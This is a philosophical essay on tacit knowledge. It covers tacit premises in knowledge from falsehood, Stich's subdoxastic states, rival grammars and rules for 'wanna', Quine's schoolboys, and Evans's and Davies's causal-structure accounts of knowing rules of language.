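Their account fits the handouts well, and it can be extended to the navigator.

| | Handouts | Navigator |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The count came to 53. | Stars have set about four minutes earlier each night. |
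| Falsehood | There are exactly 53 people. | A sphere of stars turns round a motionless Earth every 23 hours and 56 minutes. |
| Tacit truth | There are 53 people, give or take a few. | The stars return to the same places every 23 hours and 56 minutes. |
| Conclusion | 100 handouts are enough. | The star will set at about four minutes to nine. |

Federico Luzzi's 2019 book criticises replies of this type, mainly discussing Martin Montminy's version. Montminy says that Warfield knows dispositionally that there are approximately 53 people, which means roughly that he is disposed to judge so consciously if the question comes up. Luzzi objects that Warfield's only ground for "approximately 53" is his false belief in "exactly 53", so his conclusion still rests indirectly on the falsehood. Ball and Blome-Tillmann answer that the approximate belief rests directly on the result of the count. Warfield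 did get 53, and that result supports "approximately 53" whether or not it is exactly right.

They also distinguish tacit belief from dispositional belief. For them, a tacit belief is an actual state that can cause other beliefs while remaining unconscious, whereas a merely dispositional belief is one the person would form or bring to mind under suitable conditions.

The distinction matters most for Luzzi's example of the red balls. Suppose twenty red balls in a row, each put back after it is drawn, would be just enough for someone to know that the next ball from a bag will be red. Every morning Gladys draws one ball from a random bag in her office, puts it back, and leaves the bag in the common room if the ball was red. Sam, who knows about this routine, finds the bag and draws nineteen red balls. Having momentarily forgotten about Gladys's draw, she concludes that the next ball will be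 red. Her own draws are one too few for her to know this. But she is disposed to recognise that there have been twenty red draws, so if dispositional knowledge of a suitable truth were enough, she would know her conclusion after all.

Ball and Blome-Tillmann reply that Sam could have used Gladys's draw but didn't. The draw played no part in producing her belief, so it can't justify that belief. This seems right, and it is a useful warning for anyone attributing tacit premises, since someone may have a premise available without reasoning from it.

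In another of Luzzi's examples, taken from Branden Fitelson, a man looks at his watch at 2:56 and sees that it reads 2:58. He infers that it is exactly 2:58, and from this that it is approximately 2:58, having just learned from his logic professor that precision entails approximation. Luzzi stipulates that the man believes the approximate time only because he deduced it from the exact time. Ball and Blome-Tillmann think this psychologically implausible. If someone told the man that it wasn't exactly 2:58, he would still believe that it was approximately 2:58, which suggests that this belief rested on the watch reading all along. If a man could have only the false premise as his basis, they say, he wouldn't know the approximate time.

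Luzzi complains that this makes people implausibly insensitive to the character of their own reasoning. Ball and Blome-Tillmann reply that research suggests people are often unaware of what causes their beliefs. It would be odd for a defender of tacit knowledge to object to that.

In Roy Sorensen's example, Mini believes but doesn't know the true premise that some deductive arguments don't go from the general to the particular. She then infers this claim from itself. Her inference is valid and is itself an argument of this kind, so Sorensen says that she comes to know her conclusion. Ball and Blome-Tillmann reply that she knows it only if she notices this feature of her argument, in which case her knowledge rests on what she noticed and not on the premise. Someone who guesses that water is H2O and then infers that water is H2O doesn't come to know it that way.

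### Whether anything else supports the tacit truth

The danger is that a defender of counter closure can supply a tacit truth whenever one is needed. The defender can say that someone tacitly relied on a suitable truth if we judge that she knows her conclusion, and that the truth was only available to her if we judge that she doesn't. That would protect the principle from any counterexample, but we would learn nothing about anyone's mind.

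Ball and Blome-Tillmann argue that psychology independently supports their view. Hermann von Helmholtz appealed to unconscious inference in perception in the nineteenth century, and many psychologists now model both perception and thinking as unconscious reasoning about probabilities. Others distinguish fast, automatic reasoning from slow, deliberate reasoning. Even prominent critics of that distinction, such as Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer, accept that intuitive reasoning occurs and disagree only about how it works. This evidence makes it reasonable to think that people sometimes reason from tacit beliefs, but it doesn't show that Warfield tacitly believed that there were 53 people, give or take a few.

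Their point about the watch is better evidence, because it concerns what a particular man would do, but it is not conclusive. On hearing that the exact time was wrong, he might form the approximate belief on the spot, and his answer would be the same as if he had held that belief all along.

Another test is to change the numbers. Suppose Warfield had counted 99 people. Someone who relied on "exactly 99" would be satisfied with 100 handouts, while someone who relied on "99, give or take a few" would count again or print more. If Warfield were cautious when his count was close to the number of handouts and relaxed when it was far below, we would have a reason, independent of whether we think he knows his conclusion, to attribute the approximate belief to him. He might reason differently in the two situations, but attributing the approximate belief makes a prediction that could turn out to be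 false.

In *Thought* (1973), Gilbert Harman proposed using our judgements about knowledge as evidence of unconscious inference. He held that reasoning can't give anyone knowledge if it depends essentially on a false step. Suppose a woman sees what looks like a candle straight ahead. She is looking into a mirror that reflects a candle off to one side, but there happens to be another candle behind the mirror. Her belief that there is a candle ahead is true, yet most people would deny that she knows it. She isn't aware of having reasoned, but on Harman's approach, the best explanation of our verdict is that she unconsciously inferred that a candle straight ahead was causing what she saw, and this step was false.

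Ball and Blome-Tillmann reason similarly from the opposite verdict. They start from the verdict that Warfield knows his conclusion and infer that he must have relied on a truth. Harman's method is ingenious, but our verdicts about knowledge often depend on facts outside the person's head. In an example of Alvin Goldman's, a driver looks at a real barn in a district that he doesn't realize is full of barn façades. Many people deny that he knows it is a barn, but would say he knew if the façades weren't there. We might explain this in Harman's way by crediting the driver with a tacit assumption that whatever looks like a barn in the district is one. That assumption would be true in an ordinary district but is false in this one, so it fits both verdicts. But the driver's thinking is the same in both districts, so we can't tell from the verdicts whether he made the assumption.

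Stich's criticism of another argument in Harman's book applies here too. Harman suggests that it is natural to say that perceivers infer things, just as it is natural to say that computers do. Stich answers that what matters is whether the process leading to a perceptual belief resembles ordinary inference, and that research has to settle this. Similarly, our intuitions about the woman and the candle might suggest where to look for an unconscious inference, but they are poor evidence that one took place.

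### Whether the tacit premise is a belief

Most philosophers hold that knowing something requires believing it. If the speaker's tacit premise isn't a belief, the attribution principle can fail even when the premise is true and only a deduction from it explains her verdict.

In 1978 Stich gave the name "subdoxastic" to states that help produce beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. One of his examples comes from Bela Julesz's experiments with random patterns of black and white dots. People saw no depth when Julesz showed each eye an identical copy of a pattern, but when he shifted part of one copy sideways, that part seemed to stand in front of the rest or behind it. They could report the depth but couldn't say why they saw it. Some state of the visual system must carry information about the difference between the two images, but it would be strange to say that the viewer believes a dot on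 her left retina lies slightly nearer her nose than its partner on the right. Stich also counts whatever states store information about grammar as subdoxastic.

Stich gives two reasons for denying that such states are beliefs. One is that people can normally bring their beliefs to mind and report them, a condition much like his earlier marks of undisputed knowledge. He allows an exception for the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis, where some mechanism is supposed to block access that the patient would otherwise have, but nobody has found such a mechanism for speakers' knowledge of their grammar.

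An experiment by Eckhard Hess is a less clear case. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one of which he had retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but generally couldn't identify any difference. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if he had asked about them. Stich thinks they would then have formed a new belief, whereas someone who is asked for her mother's maiden name recalls a belief she already had. He may be right, but he relies on an intuition that he admits is weaker here than in his other examples. The same doubt arose about the man with the watch, because we can't tell from his answer when he formed his belief.

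Stich's other reason is that beliefs combine freely in inference, whereas subdoxastic states are largely isolated. If someone believes that it is raining, and learns that the match is off if it rains, she will probably infer that the match is off. Johnson and Lepore adapt one of Stich's examples of an isolated state. Suppose that your grammar contains a certain rule about noun phrases. A wealthy theorist tells you that if noun phrases obey that rule, you will receive a million dollars, and you believe her. The rule and your new belief together imply that you are about to be rich, but you don't draw that conclusion. Someone who explicitly believed the rule, even mistakenly, would draw it.

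Stich supposes only for the sake of argument that speakers store rules, and he suspects that they don't. He also doesn't claim that beliefs are perfectly integrated, since nobody draws every conclusion that her beliefs allow. Sam, for example, failed to use his belief that Gladys had drawn a red ball. But a reminder would have been enough for Sam, while no reminder will help the speaker use her stored rule to work out whether she will get the money. This is a large difference of degree.

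Isolation also makes it harder to say what a state's content is. Stich remarks that if a subdoxastic state were a belief, we couldn't say which belief it was. If the navigator's premise affects only her predictions about when stars will set, she will have no expectations about pendulums that could reveal whether it concerns a motionless Earth. Then perhaps nothing makes it the false premise about a sphere rather than the true one about returning stars. In that case we can't apply the soundness requirement to her, because she has no definite premise whose truth we could check.

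Harman did not accept Stich's distinction. He held that perceptual inference starts from the stimulation of the retina, which serves as its evidence. Since the perceiver uses these stimulations as people use beliefs, Harman saw some reason to say that she believes them. The argument assumes that all inference is from beliefs to beliefs. Stich agrees that inference may well reach deep into perception, but he would rather give up that assumption than say that people have beliefs about what is happening on their retinas. He argues that the dispute is more than verbal, because if we called all these states beliefs, psychologists would need a new term for the ones that people can report and use freely.

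If Stich is right, a tacit deduction can start from something that isn't a belief. A speaker might reach her verdict on "Who do you wanna win?" by a real inference from a true rule and still not know the rule.

### Concepts the speaker lacks

Another argument against tacit belief is that people can't believe something without having the concepts it involves. To believe that a whale is a mammal, someone needs the concept of a mammal. To believe the "wanna" rule, she would need the concept of an empty place left by a moved word, which most speakers have never heard of. The problem is worse for rules of meaning. A semanticist might treat the meaning of "green" as a function from possible worlds to functions from objects to truth values, and Waights Hickman grants that an ordinary speaker may have no concept of a function.

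Waights Hickman replies that the argument confuses a fact with a theorist's way of describing it. Whether a speaker knows that "green" means what it does depends on her relation to that fact, not on whether she would understand the semanticist's account of it. Waights Hickman adds that if knowing something required being able to recognise a correct statement of it, infants and animals would know nothing.

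Waights Hickman takes an imaginary example from Crispin Wright, in which small children learn to play chess before they can speak. They respond intelligently to positions they have never seen, and it is hard to see how they could do this without reasoning from the rules. Waights Hickman imagines they would also object to illegal moves and show each other the permitted ones. If they later learned to state the rules, she says, it would be like learning the name of something already familiar.

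The chess example shows that children could have a concept without a word for it. But these children can use what they know in several ways, such as planning an attack or correcting an opponent. A speaker's supposed concept of an empty place in a sentence seems to have no use outside processing sentences. Davies answers that the speaker has the concept only tacitly. This is consistent, but someone who doubts that an isolated state can be a belief will equally doubt that anything so isolated can be a concept.

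### "Cognize" and knowledge of meaning

According to Johnson and Lepore, philosophers who think it "outrageous", as Colin McGinn did in 1981, to call a speaker's relation to her grammar knowledge might follow Chomsky and say instead that she "cognizes" the grammar. The main reason for saying so is that it explains her competence better than any rival hypothesis. Johnson and Lepore also ask how much it matters whether these states are beliefs. It matters to Michael Dummett, who wanted a theory of meaning to explain how using language is rational, but it may not matter at all to someone who only wants to explain how people understand sentences.

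Replacing "know" with "cognize" changes what the argument can prove. Nobody can know that the Earth is motionless, but the navigator can cognize it unless we stipulate that people cognize only truths. The soundness requirement then no longer applies, and neither do the worries about belief and concepts, leaving only a claim about which internal states explain her behaviour. That may be all psychologists want, but it doesn't establish that anyone knows the principles of grammar, as defenders of tacit knowledge set out to show.

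Waights Hickman thinks we can keep the word "know", at least for meaning. She defends the view that a fact can be someone's reason for acting only if that person knows it, and she argues that facts about meaning are among our reasons for choosing words. She means this argument to answer Gareth Evans, who held that a speaker's tacit knowledge serves only to produce and understand speech and can't interact with the speaker's other beliefs.

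In one of her examples, David wants to arrange a shopping trip with Natalia without letting Jane find out that they will be looking for a present for her. Jane doesn't speak Spanish, so he suggests that they go to the market and look for a "regalo". His knowledge that the word means "gift" is hardly an isolated state, since he uses it together with his beliefs about who will understand the word and his wish to keep the secret.

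David could easily say what "regalo" means, though, so his knowledge of it isn't tacit. Waights Hickman's examples of sentence structure are stronger. Most people can see that "John saw the man with binoculars" has two meanings, and they may pause in a certain place to make the intended one clear. She argues that they are responding to the way the meaning depends on how the words are grouped, though they couldn't state this dependence. This is good evidence that speakers can deliberately use some knowledge they can't state. She doesn't claim to have shown this for every fact about meaning, and she allows that some knowledge of language may be merely tacit.

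Waights Hickman suggests that there may be parallel arguments for syntax, but it is hard to find one for "wanna". An actor playing a foreigner might deliberately say "Who do you wanna win?" to show that his character is still learning English. He would be using his knowledge of English for an unusual purpose and combining it with his beliefs about the character and the audience. But he could choose the line simply because it sounds wrong to him, without using any knowledge of the rule that makes it wrong.

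## Why the explanation must be the only one

A conclusion follows from many true premises, so the truth of a premise can't show that a speaker relied on it. Suppose the "wanna" rule is true and, combined with the structure of "Who do you wanna win?", implies that the question is unacceptable. The same conclusion follows from the longer premise that the rule holds and gold atoms have 79 protons, because adding a truth to the premises of a sound argument leaves it sound. So if soundness were enough for tacit knowledge, a six-year-old who knew that the question was unacceptable would tacitly know the number of protons in a gold atom. Since we could have added any other truth, she would tacitly know every truth.

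The third line of the attribution principle, the unique-explanation requirement, is meant to prevent this. Only a tacit deduction from r may explain A's knowledge of p, so no rival account may explain that knowledge without A's knowing r. The premise that the rule holds and gold has 79 protons fails this requirement, because the child could have reached her verdict from the rule alone. The rivals to the rule that matter are accounts on which she doesn't know it. That premise about gold isn't one of these, since anyone who knew it would know the rule.

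The weakest premise that entails that the question is unacceptable is the conclusion itself. Deducing the conclusion from that premise is sound but doesn't explain how she knows it, so asking for the weakest premise isn't enough. The rule is worth attributing to her because it would also explain her verdicts on many other questions, including ones she has never heard. But a different rule might explain the same verdicts.

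### Two grammars for the same strings

Imagine a language whose only sentences are "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on. Here are two grammars for it, in which S stands for "sentence", the arrow means "may consist of", and the bar means "or":

- Front grammar: S → aS | a
- Back grammar: S → Sa | a

The front grammar builds a longer sentence by putting an "a" in front of a shorter one, and the back grammar does so by putting an "a" behind it. They produce "aaa" as follows:

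| | Front grammar | Back grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Start | S | S |
| Step 1 | aS | Sa |
| Step 2 | aaS | Saa |
| Step 3 | aaa | aaa |
| Grouping | a(a(a)) | ((a)a)a |

To produce a string of n letters, either grammar uses its longer option n − 1 times and then replaces the remaining S with "a". Both therefore produce the same strings, exactly one of each length. But they group the letters differently. In the front grammar, the shorter sentence inside "aaa" is its last two letters, and in the back grammar it is the first two. If we only ask a speaker which strings are sentences, her answers will never favour one grammar over the other.

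We can't use soundness to choose between them either. We can word the front grammar's longer option as "An 'a' followed by a sentence is a sentence", and the back grammar's as "A sentence followed by an 'a' is a sentence". Both statements are true of this language. Each gives a sound argument that "aaa" is a sentence, and someone could consistently believe both. The grammars conflict only if we add that a string is really built in only one of these ways. Then at most one grammar is right, but we have to explain what would make it right, since the list of sentences doesn't.

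The same problem arises for theories of meaning. Some philosophers model a speaker's knowledge of meaning as a set of axioms about words, from which theorems about whole sentences follow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that different sets of axioms can yield the same theorems. So even if we knew exactly what a speaker takes every sentence to mean, we might still be unable to tell which axioms she knows.

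### Rival rules for "wanna"

Linguists have proposed rivals to the "wanna" rule. Goodall reports that some linguists treat "wanna" as a separate word with its own restrictions. For example, "wanna" could be a verb that requires the person who wants something to be the person who does it. In "Who do you wanna beat?", you do both the wanting and the beating, and "who" refers to the loser. In "Who do you wanna win?", you would have to be the winner, which leaves no role for "who". "What do you wanna win?" is fine because "what" can refer to the prize.

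This separate-word rule gives the right verdict on all three questions without involving an empty place or any merging of sounds. If we only have to explain an ordinary speaker's verdicts on these questions, we can't say that a deduction from the empty-place rule is the only explanation.

But the two rules differ elsewhere. If "wanna" already includes the "to", we would expect the verbs after it to appear without another "to", as in "I wanna dance and sing". That would explain why "I wanna dance and to sing" is bad, which the empty-place rule doesn't explain. So unlike the front and back grammars, these rules aren't behaviourally equivalent, and evidence can favour one of them. But a defender of the empty-place rule could add a clause about "and", and keep adding clauses until the two rules agreed about every sentence anyone had thought of testing.

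Johnston supposes that several incompatible rules, R, R' and R'', all fit a speaker's verbal behaviour. Defenders of tacit knowledge need to say that explaining her behaviour requires R, but with R' and R'' available, they can say only that R would explain it. R has then "lost its special status", and we can conclude at most that she tacitly knows one of the rules, though we can't specify which.

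Johnston concludes that the speaker has one definite rule, not a vague or disjunctive one, even though the investigator is left with a list of possible rules. Similarly, a teacher who sees a correct answer to a long multiplication with no working shown may conclude that the pupil used one of two methods, although the pupil used a particular one.

Such a list can still be informative if its members have something in common. Both "wanna" rules imply that the form is unacceptable when the person who wants is not the person who would win, so we might credit the speaker with knowing this too, whichever rule she has. But if tacit premises are as isolated as Stich thinks, she may not have drawn even the obvious general consequences of her rule, so we need separate evidence that she knows this one.

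### Rivals that involve no knowledge

Johnston can say that the speaker knows one of the rules only because she has granted, for the sake of argument, that speakers have tacit knowledge of some rules. Her sparrow example shows how much she is granting. Another of her possible explanations of nest building is that a colony of tiny sparrows in a sparrow's head gives the orders. The tiny sparrows might know how to build a nest, but Johnston doesn't count this as the sparrow knowing. Fodor presumably would, since he held that whatever belongs to the little man in your head belongs to you.

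Rival explanations can therefore undermine the attribution in two ways. In some, the speaker tacitly knows a different premise, such as the separate-word rule. If every surviving explanation includes a premise she tacitly knows, then she tacitly knows something, but we are unsure what. In others, she tacitly knows no premise and works like Tienson's sentence-printing machine. If even one of these survives, we can't conclude that she tacitly knows any rule.

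Evidence against one kind of rival explanation may not count against the other. Linguists might show that the empty-place rule fits English better than the separate-word rule. That would be good evidence about English, but it wouldn't exclude a mechanism that acts in accordance with the empty-place rule without containing a statement of it. A defender of tacit knowledge has to compare the rules and then separately argue that the speaker has the better-fitting rule as a premise.

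### Lewis on ranking grammars

If several grammars fit, we need a method for ranking them before we can attribute the best one. Johnston cites a remark in David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) to the effect that we must treat the alternatives as equals unless we have a privileged method for evaluating them. She adds that Stich's opponents have no more of a method than he does.

Lewis had less need of a single correct grammar than Chomsky did. For Lewis, a language is a pairing of sentences with meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he thought such a language is realized in a population when it describes a convention governing their behavior, whereas Chomsky thought a language is realized in an individual whose brain represents it. *David Lewis and his place in the history of formal semantics* (Kratzer 2021) describes this convention as a regularity of telling the truth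 in the language, and reports that Lewis meant his theory to cover languages with or without grammars. His own example in *Convention* was English with the kind of grammar that Chomsky's followers were then writing. He could use such a grammar to specify the language without claiming that English speakers use it.

Lewis went further in a later paper, "Languages and Language" (1975). *‘I’ before ‘E’* (2012), a Faculty of Language blog post that defends Chomsky's side, quotes him as knowing "no promising way to make objective sense" of the claim that a population uses one grammar and not another that generates the same language. On this view, we might use a better method of ranking grammars to find the more convenient one, but there may be no fact about the speakers that settles which one they use.

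### Quine's schoolboys

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two schools in Denmark. The boys in one learn English from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and the boys in the other from a streamlined one by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Quine supposes that the two grammars determine exactly the same sentences, although he admits the real ones differ at some points. The boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned it.

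For Quine, a rule guides someone's behaviour only if he knows the rule and can state it. By this standard, no rules guide native speakers of English except a few they learned at school. If two grammars yield the same sentences and both fit native speech, Quine counts both as correct. Chomsky wanted something between fitting and guiding, where a speaker follows a rule he can't state. He would then have to say that native speakers unconsciously follow one of the two grammars.

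Quine did not dismiss this claim, but he asked what would count as evidence for it. He argued that it must be connected somehow with how speakers are disposed to behave in observable circumstances. Their judgments about which strings are well formed can't provide the evidence, because both grammars generate the same strings. He suggested that the evidence might be speakers' willingness to make certain transformations or inferences and not others.

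This suggestion works better than Quine's tone may imply. In the phrase "old men and women", we can group "old" with "men" alone or with "men and women". If someone hears that only old men and women may board, and infers that a young woman has to wait, she has probably grouped the phrase the second way. Grouping therefore affects what she infers as well as which strings she accepts. We can't use this test on the language of "a"s, because its sentences don't mean anything. Even in English, two grammars could produce the same groupings by different rules, and then such inferences wouldn't distinguish them.

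Quine also considered asking native speakers what a string's real parts are. One grammar might divide "ABC" into "AB" and "C", and another into "A" and "BC". He objected that we don't understand our own question, because we are still looking for a test of what "real part" means. He called this an "oddly warped circle". If the speakers all gave the same answer, they might group the string in the same way, or they might only understand an obscure question in the same way.

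Quine describes an experiment that tried to avoid this problem for another obscure notion, that of a sentence being true purely because of what its words mean. Researchers in Geneva drew up several untitled lists, one containing only sentences they thought were true in this way and the others with unrelated themes. Subjects then sorted further sentences into the lists that seemed to suit them, so nobody had to understand a question about meaning. Quine reports that the results were "at best indecisive". Someone could try the same method on groupings, but a clear result would be open to Stich's interpretation, that the subjects had noticed a similarity without knowing any rule.

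Quine acknowledged that linguists have a good reason to care about groupings even if speakers have no unconscious preference among them. Rules for new sentences are often easier to state if we have recorded how the old ones are built up. He cited Peter Geach's example "The philosopher whose most eminent pupil was Plato was bald", which contains the words "Plato was bald" even though they don't form a grammatical unit in it. A grammarian has to mark this to avoid mistakes. But such markings are useful to the grammarian whatever goes on in the speaker, so their usefulness is poor evidence that the speaker has them too.

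### Chomsky's reply

Chomsky answered that linguists are in the same position as other scientists, whose evidence never fits only one theory, a problem philosophers call the underdetermination of theory by evidence. In *Rules and Representations* (1980), he compared the linguist with an astronomer who studies the sun's interior using the light that leaves its surface. Another theory could account for the same light, but nobody concludes that nothing definite is happening inside the sun. The astronomer accepts the best theory for now and keeps looking for evidence, and Chomsky thought the linguist should do the same.

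This seems right as far as the evidence goes. Nobody has shown that judgments about strings are the only evidence about grammar we will ever have, and it would be strange to hold linguistics to a standard that astronomy couldn't meet.

Quine thought the problem with grammar was more than a lack of evidence. We understand what it would be for hydrogen to fuse inside the sun, even if we could never detect it, but he would say we don't yet understand what it is for "AB" to be a real part of "ABC" in the mind of someone who can't tell us so. He had already argued something similar about translation in a reply to Chomsky, where he called the indeterminacy "parallel but additional" to ordinary underdetermination. Two translations of a foreign language might both fit every fact about its speakers, including facts about their nerves that nobody will ever discover. He was more cautious about grammar,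 and allowed that further inquiry could convince him that speakers have one system implicitly in mind, provided that someone clarified the criteria.

Martin and Smith (1974) separate two ideas in Quine's work. The first is that any inference from observation to theory involves guesswork, and the second is that one expression translates another only relative to a manual of translation. In grammar, the guesswork would leave us unsure whether "AB" is a part of "ABC". The relativity would mean that it is a part according to one grammar and not according to another, and that there is no further fact about whether it is. Martin and Smith add that Quine extended both ideas to every other kind of theory. If so, the relativity can't by itself show that grammar is worse off than astronomy, and Quine's better argument is his complaint about missing criteria.

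A simple machine shows that two procedures can always give the same results even though there is a fact about which one is in use. Faculty of Language gives two formulas for the same function:

- F(x) = |x − 1|
- F(x) = +√(x² − 2x + 1)

For x = 4, the short formula subtracts 1 to get 3. The long one works out 16 − 8 + 1 = 9 and takes the square root, which is also 3. They agree for every number. But an engineer who opened the machine could find out whether it had squared anything. The machine's limits might also show which formula it used. If it couldn't hold a number above a million, the long formula would fail at x = 2,000, because it requires squaring 2,000, but the short one would still work. Faculty of Language doubts that Lewis would have called it senseless to say that such a machine uses one procedure and not the other, and it is hard to see why he should have.

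The example shows that the same outputs can come from different procedures. It doesn't show that speakers are like the machine, because somebody designed the machine to follow a formula. A different machine might look up its answers in a stored table and use neither formula. There would still be a fact about how it works, but asking which formula it uses would wrongly assume that it uses one. A speaker could be like that too. When we can't say which of two rules she uses, she may use one of them without our knowing which, she may use neither, or there may be no fact about her that settles the question.

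Faculty of Language also argues that the set of sentences and meanings isn't a full explanation, because the set itself needs explaining. For example, the question "Was the guest who fed waffles fed the parking meter?" can only be used to ask whether somebody fed a parking meter to a guest, not whether a guest who was given waffles then put money in a meter, although the second would be a far more sensible thing to ask. If English is just a set of sentences paired with meanings, it is unclear why children learn the set with the absurd meaning and not a slightly larger one that also includes the sensible meaning. The paper suggests that children acquire procedures that allow only certain ambiguities. This is a good reason to look for procedures, but it gives less support to any particular one, because two procedures could rule out the same meanings.

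### What "can only be explained" could mean

Whether rivals like these defeat an attribution depends on how we read the third line of the attribution principle. If "can only be explained" means that no other explanation is possible, the principle is too strict even for ordinary knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from Ernest LePore in which Arabella yells "It's almost midnight!" and Cinderella starts running. We suppose that Cinderella now believes it is almost midnight because she knows what the sentence means. But she might know no English, and someone might have trained her to form this belief whenever she hears that noise. If the mere possibility of such an explanation defeated the attribution, we could hardly ever infer what anybody knows.

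Johnston sometimes seems to read the line this way, as when she objects that incompatible sets of rules can fit the same behaviour. But she would accept R if a privileged method of evaluation favoured it, so her considered view must be that R can have rivals but must be better than them.

On that weaker reading, no other explanation is as good. The encyclopedia describes the usual arguments for knowledge of language roughly this way, as claims that such knowledge "best (or, perhaps, only)" explains what speakers do. It calls this a legitimate form of argument but adds that an opponent may find a simpler explanation that doesn't involve knowledge. Much depends on what counts as simple. The front and back grammars are mirror images with the same number of symbols, so neither is simpler. The separate-word rule looks simpler if we only want to explain "wanna", but the empty-place rule might be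 simpler overall if the same principle also explained other facts about questions, in English or other languages.

Quine saw a further difficulty with relying on simplicity. If all the rivals to the simplest grammar are hopelessly complicated, the linguist can carry on as before, choosing the simplest rules that yield the right sentences, and the claim about the speaker's mind adds nothing to the method. The claim makes a difference to the method only if there are other manageable grammars, and then simplicity may not be enough to decide between them. Chomsky could answer that even when the method stays the same, the claim adds that the simplest grammar is also the one in the speaker's head. But that needs an argument, because a grammar that is simple on paper may not be simple for a brain. Similarly, a machine that could square numbers and take positive roots, but could not drop a minus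 sign, would have to use the longer formula for F.

The best explanation can also be false. If "can only be explained" means "is best explained", all three premises of the attribution principle could be true even if the speaker has some other rule that nobody has thought of. The principle would then need "probably" in its conclusion. That seems acceptable, since most of what we believe about other people's minds is only probable.

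The line might instead mean that a tacit deduction from r actually produced A's knowledge of p. This reading comes closest to what defenders of tacit knowledge want to establish, because it doesn't matter whether A could have reached the same verdict in other ways. A Danish boy who rejects a sentence by applying Jespersen's rule has relied on that rule, even though the Latin-style grammar would have led him to the same answer. But we now need to know what makes one rule the cause rather than an equivalent one.

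The book each schoolboy learned from doesn't settle which rules he uses now. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares rules that someone uses in learning a language to the training wheels on a child's bicycle, which the cyclist later takes off. Suppose that two of the boys grow up, forget their grammar books and speak perfect English. Jespersen's rules helped to cause the way one of them speaks, but it doesn't follow that he still deduces anything from them. If he does and his friend doesn't, something must differ in how they now arrive at their verdicts, perhaps in which of those verdicts share a cause. If nothing differs, saying that they use different rules means only that they were taught differently.

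## Causal structure as the difference between rival explanations

Two people can give the same verdicts on the same sentences and still differ in which of their verdicts share a cause. Gareth Evans based an account of tacit knowledge on this difference in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). He held that a speaker tacitly knows a rule if a single internal state helps to cause her response to every sentence the rule covers. Martin Davies and Christopher Peacocke refined the idea, and Heal (1994) called Davies's version the best account of tacit knowledge then available. It seems able to meet Quine's demand for evidence, because shared causes affect how people learn, what mistakes they make and which abilities they lose together.

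### Evans's hundred sentences

Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. Every sentence is a predicate followed by a name, so the language has 100 sentences. If "a" names John and "F" means "is bald", then "Fa" means that John is bald.

One theory of meaning for this language lists the 100 sentences with their meanings. Another has 21 axioms: ten for the names, ten for the predicates, and one saying that a sentence is true if its predicate applies to whatever its name refers to. Both theories assign the same meanings, so a competent speaker's understanding of the sentences fits both.

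Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains how Evans would choose between the list and the axioms. If the list is right, the speaker has 100 separate states, one for each sentence, whereas the axioms require only 20, one for each word. On the axioms' account, her response to "Fa" involves the states for "F" and "a", and the state for "a" also helps to cause her responses to the other nine sentences about John.

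Evans thought a full account of the speaker's brain would decide the matter, but that we don't have to wait for one. If she learns "Fa" and "Gb" and can then understand "Ga" without help, she probably has a state for each word. If speakers who stop understanding "Fa" through illness tend to stop understanding the other sentences about John too, that also supports the axioms.

### Fifteen rules or 125 pronunciations

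Davies uses a reading task to make the same point in *Knowledge (Explicit, Implicit and Tacit)* (2015). Suppose the first letter of a three-letter string is b, d, f, l or m, the middle letter is a vowel, and the last letter is g, n, p, s or t. This gives 125 strings, some of which are English words, such as "bat", and some of which are not, such as "fep". If each letter always stands for the same sound, 15 rules, one for each letter, cover all the strings. Each string uses three rules, and each rule covers 25 strings because five letters can fill each of the other two positions.

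A rule reader has one state for each of the 15 rules, while a list reader has memorised 125 pronunciations separately. They read every string aloud in the same way, so both conform to the rules. But they differ in causal-explanatory structure, which is the pattern of shared and separate causes behind their transitions from letters to sounds.

| | Rule reader | List reader |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states | 15 | 125 |
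| Strings that depend on each state | 25 | 1 |
| States used for each string | 3 | 1 |
| Strings lost if one state fails | 25 | 1 |
| Strings changed by one correction | 25 | 1 |
| Fewest strings needed to learn them all | 5 | 125 |

Suppose the rule reader's state for an initial "b" fails. She can no longer read the 25 strings that begin with "b", such as "bat" and "big", although she may still manage the "at" in "bat". She reads the other 100 strings normally. If her state for "a" also fails, she loses 45 strings in total rather than 50, because five strings both begin with "b" and contain "a".

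If the list reader's state for "bat" fails, he loses "bat" and keeps the other 124 strings. If 25 of his states failed at random, he would lose 25 strings, but the chance that all 25 would have the same letter in the same position is less than one in 10^24.

Suppose that both readers have been pronouncing an initial "b" as "v", and a teacher corrects them on "bat". If the rule reader responds by changing her state for "b", she will also pronounce the other 24 strings that begin with "b" correctly. The list reader corrects only "bat" and needs 24 more lessons. For the same reason, the rule reader could learn the whole system from "bag", "den", "fip", "los" and "mut", which together contain every letter in its proper position, if she can tell which sound goes with which letter.

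A reader between these two might have five states for the first letters and 25 for endings such as "-at". She would lose 25 strings if her state for "b" failed, but only five if her state for "-at" failed. So the method can help us find out which rules a reader uses, as well as whether she uses rules at all.

The same approach suggests a test for "wanna". "These are the notes I have to read" can mean that I must read the notes or that I have them with me to read. With "hafta" in place of "have to", it can only mean that I must read them. A general version of the empty-place rule would also explain this, because on the other meaning "the notes" belongs between "have" and "to". If one state causes both restrictions, a speaker who lost it should start to accept "Who do you wanna win?" and to hear both meanings in the sentence with "hafta". If "wanna" and "hafta" are separate words with their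 own restrictions, she could lose one restriction and keep the other.

### Losses that imitate a rule

Davies saw that patterns of loss can mislead. Tim Thornton's *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes one of Davies's cases. A speaker of Evans's language has memorised the meanings of all 100 sentences separately and stores them in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. The cells need nutrients, which we can imagine flowing along the rows and columns. If the supply to John's row fails, the speaker loses the meanings of all ten sentences about John. A speaker who had a single state for the name would lose the same ten if that state failed, but this speaker has no such state.

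According to Davies, the problem is that the supply of nutrients is insensitive to the information in the cells, and would keep them working equally well if they contained nonsense. He therefore also asks how speakers revise what they know. If this speaker learns that "Fa" is really about Jim, he changes one cell, but he still takes the other nine sentences in the row to be about John.

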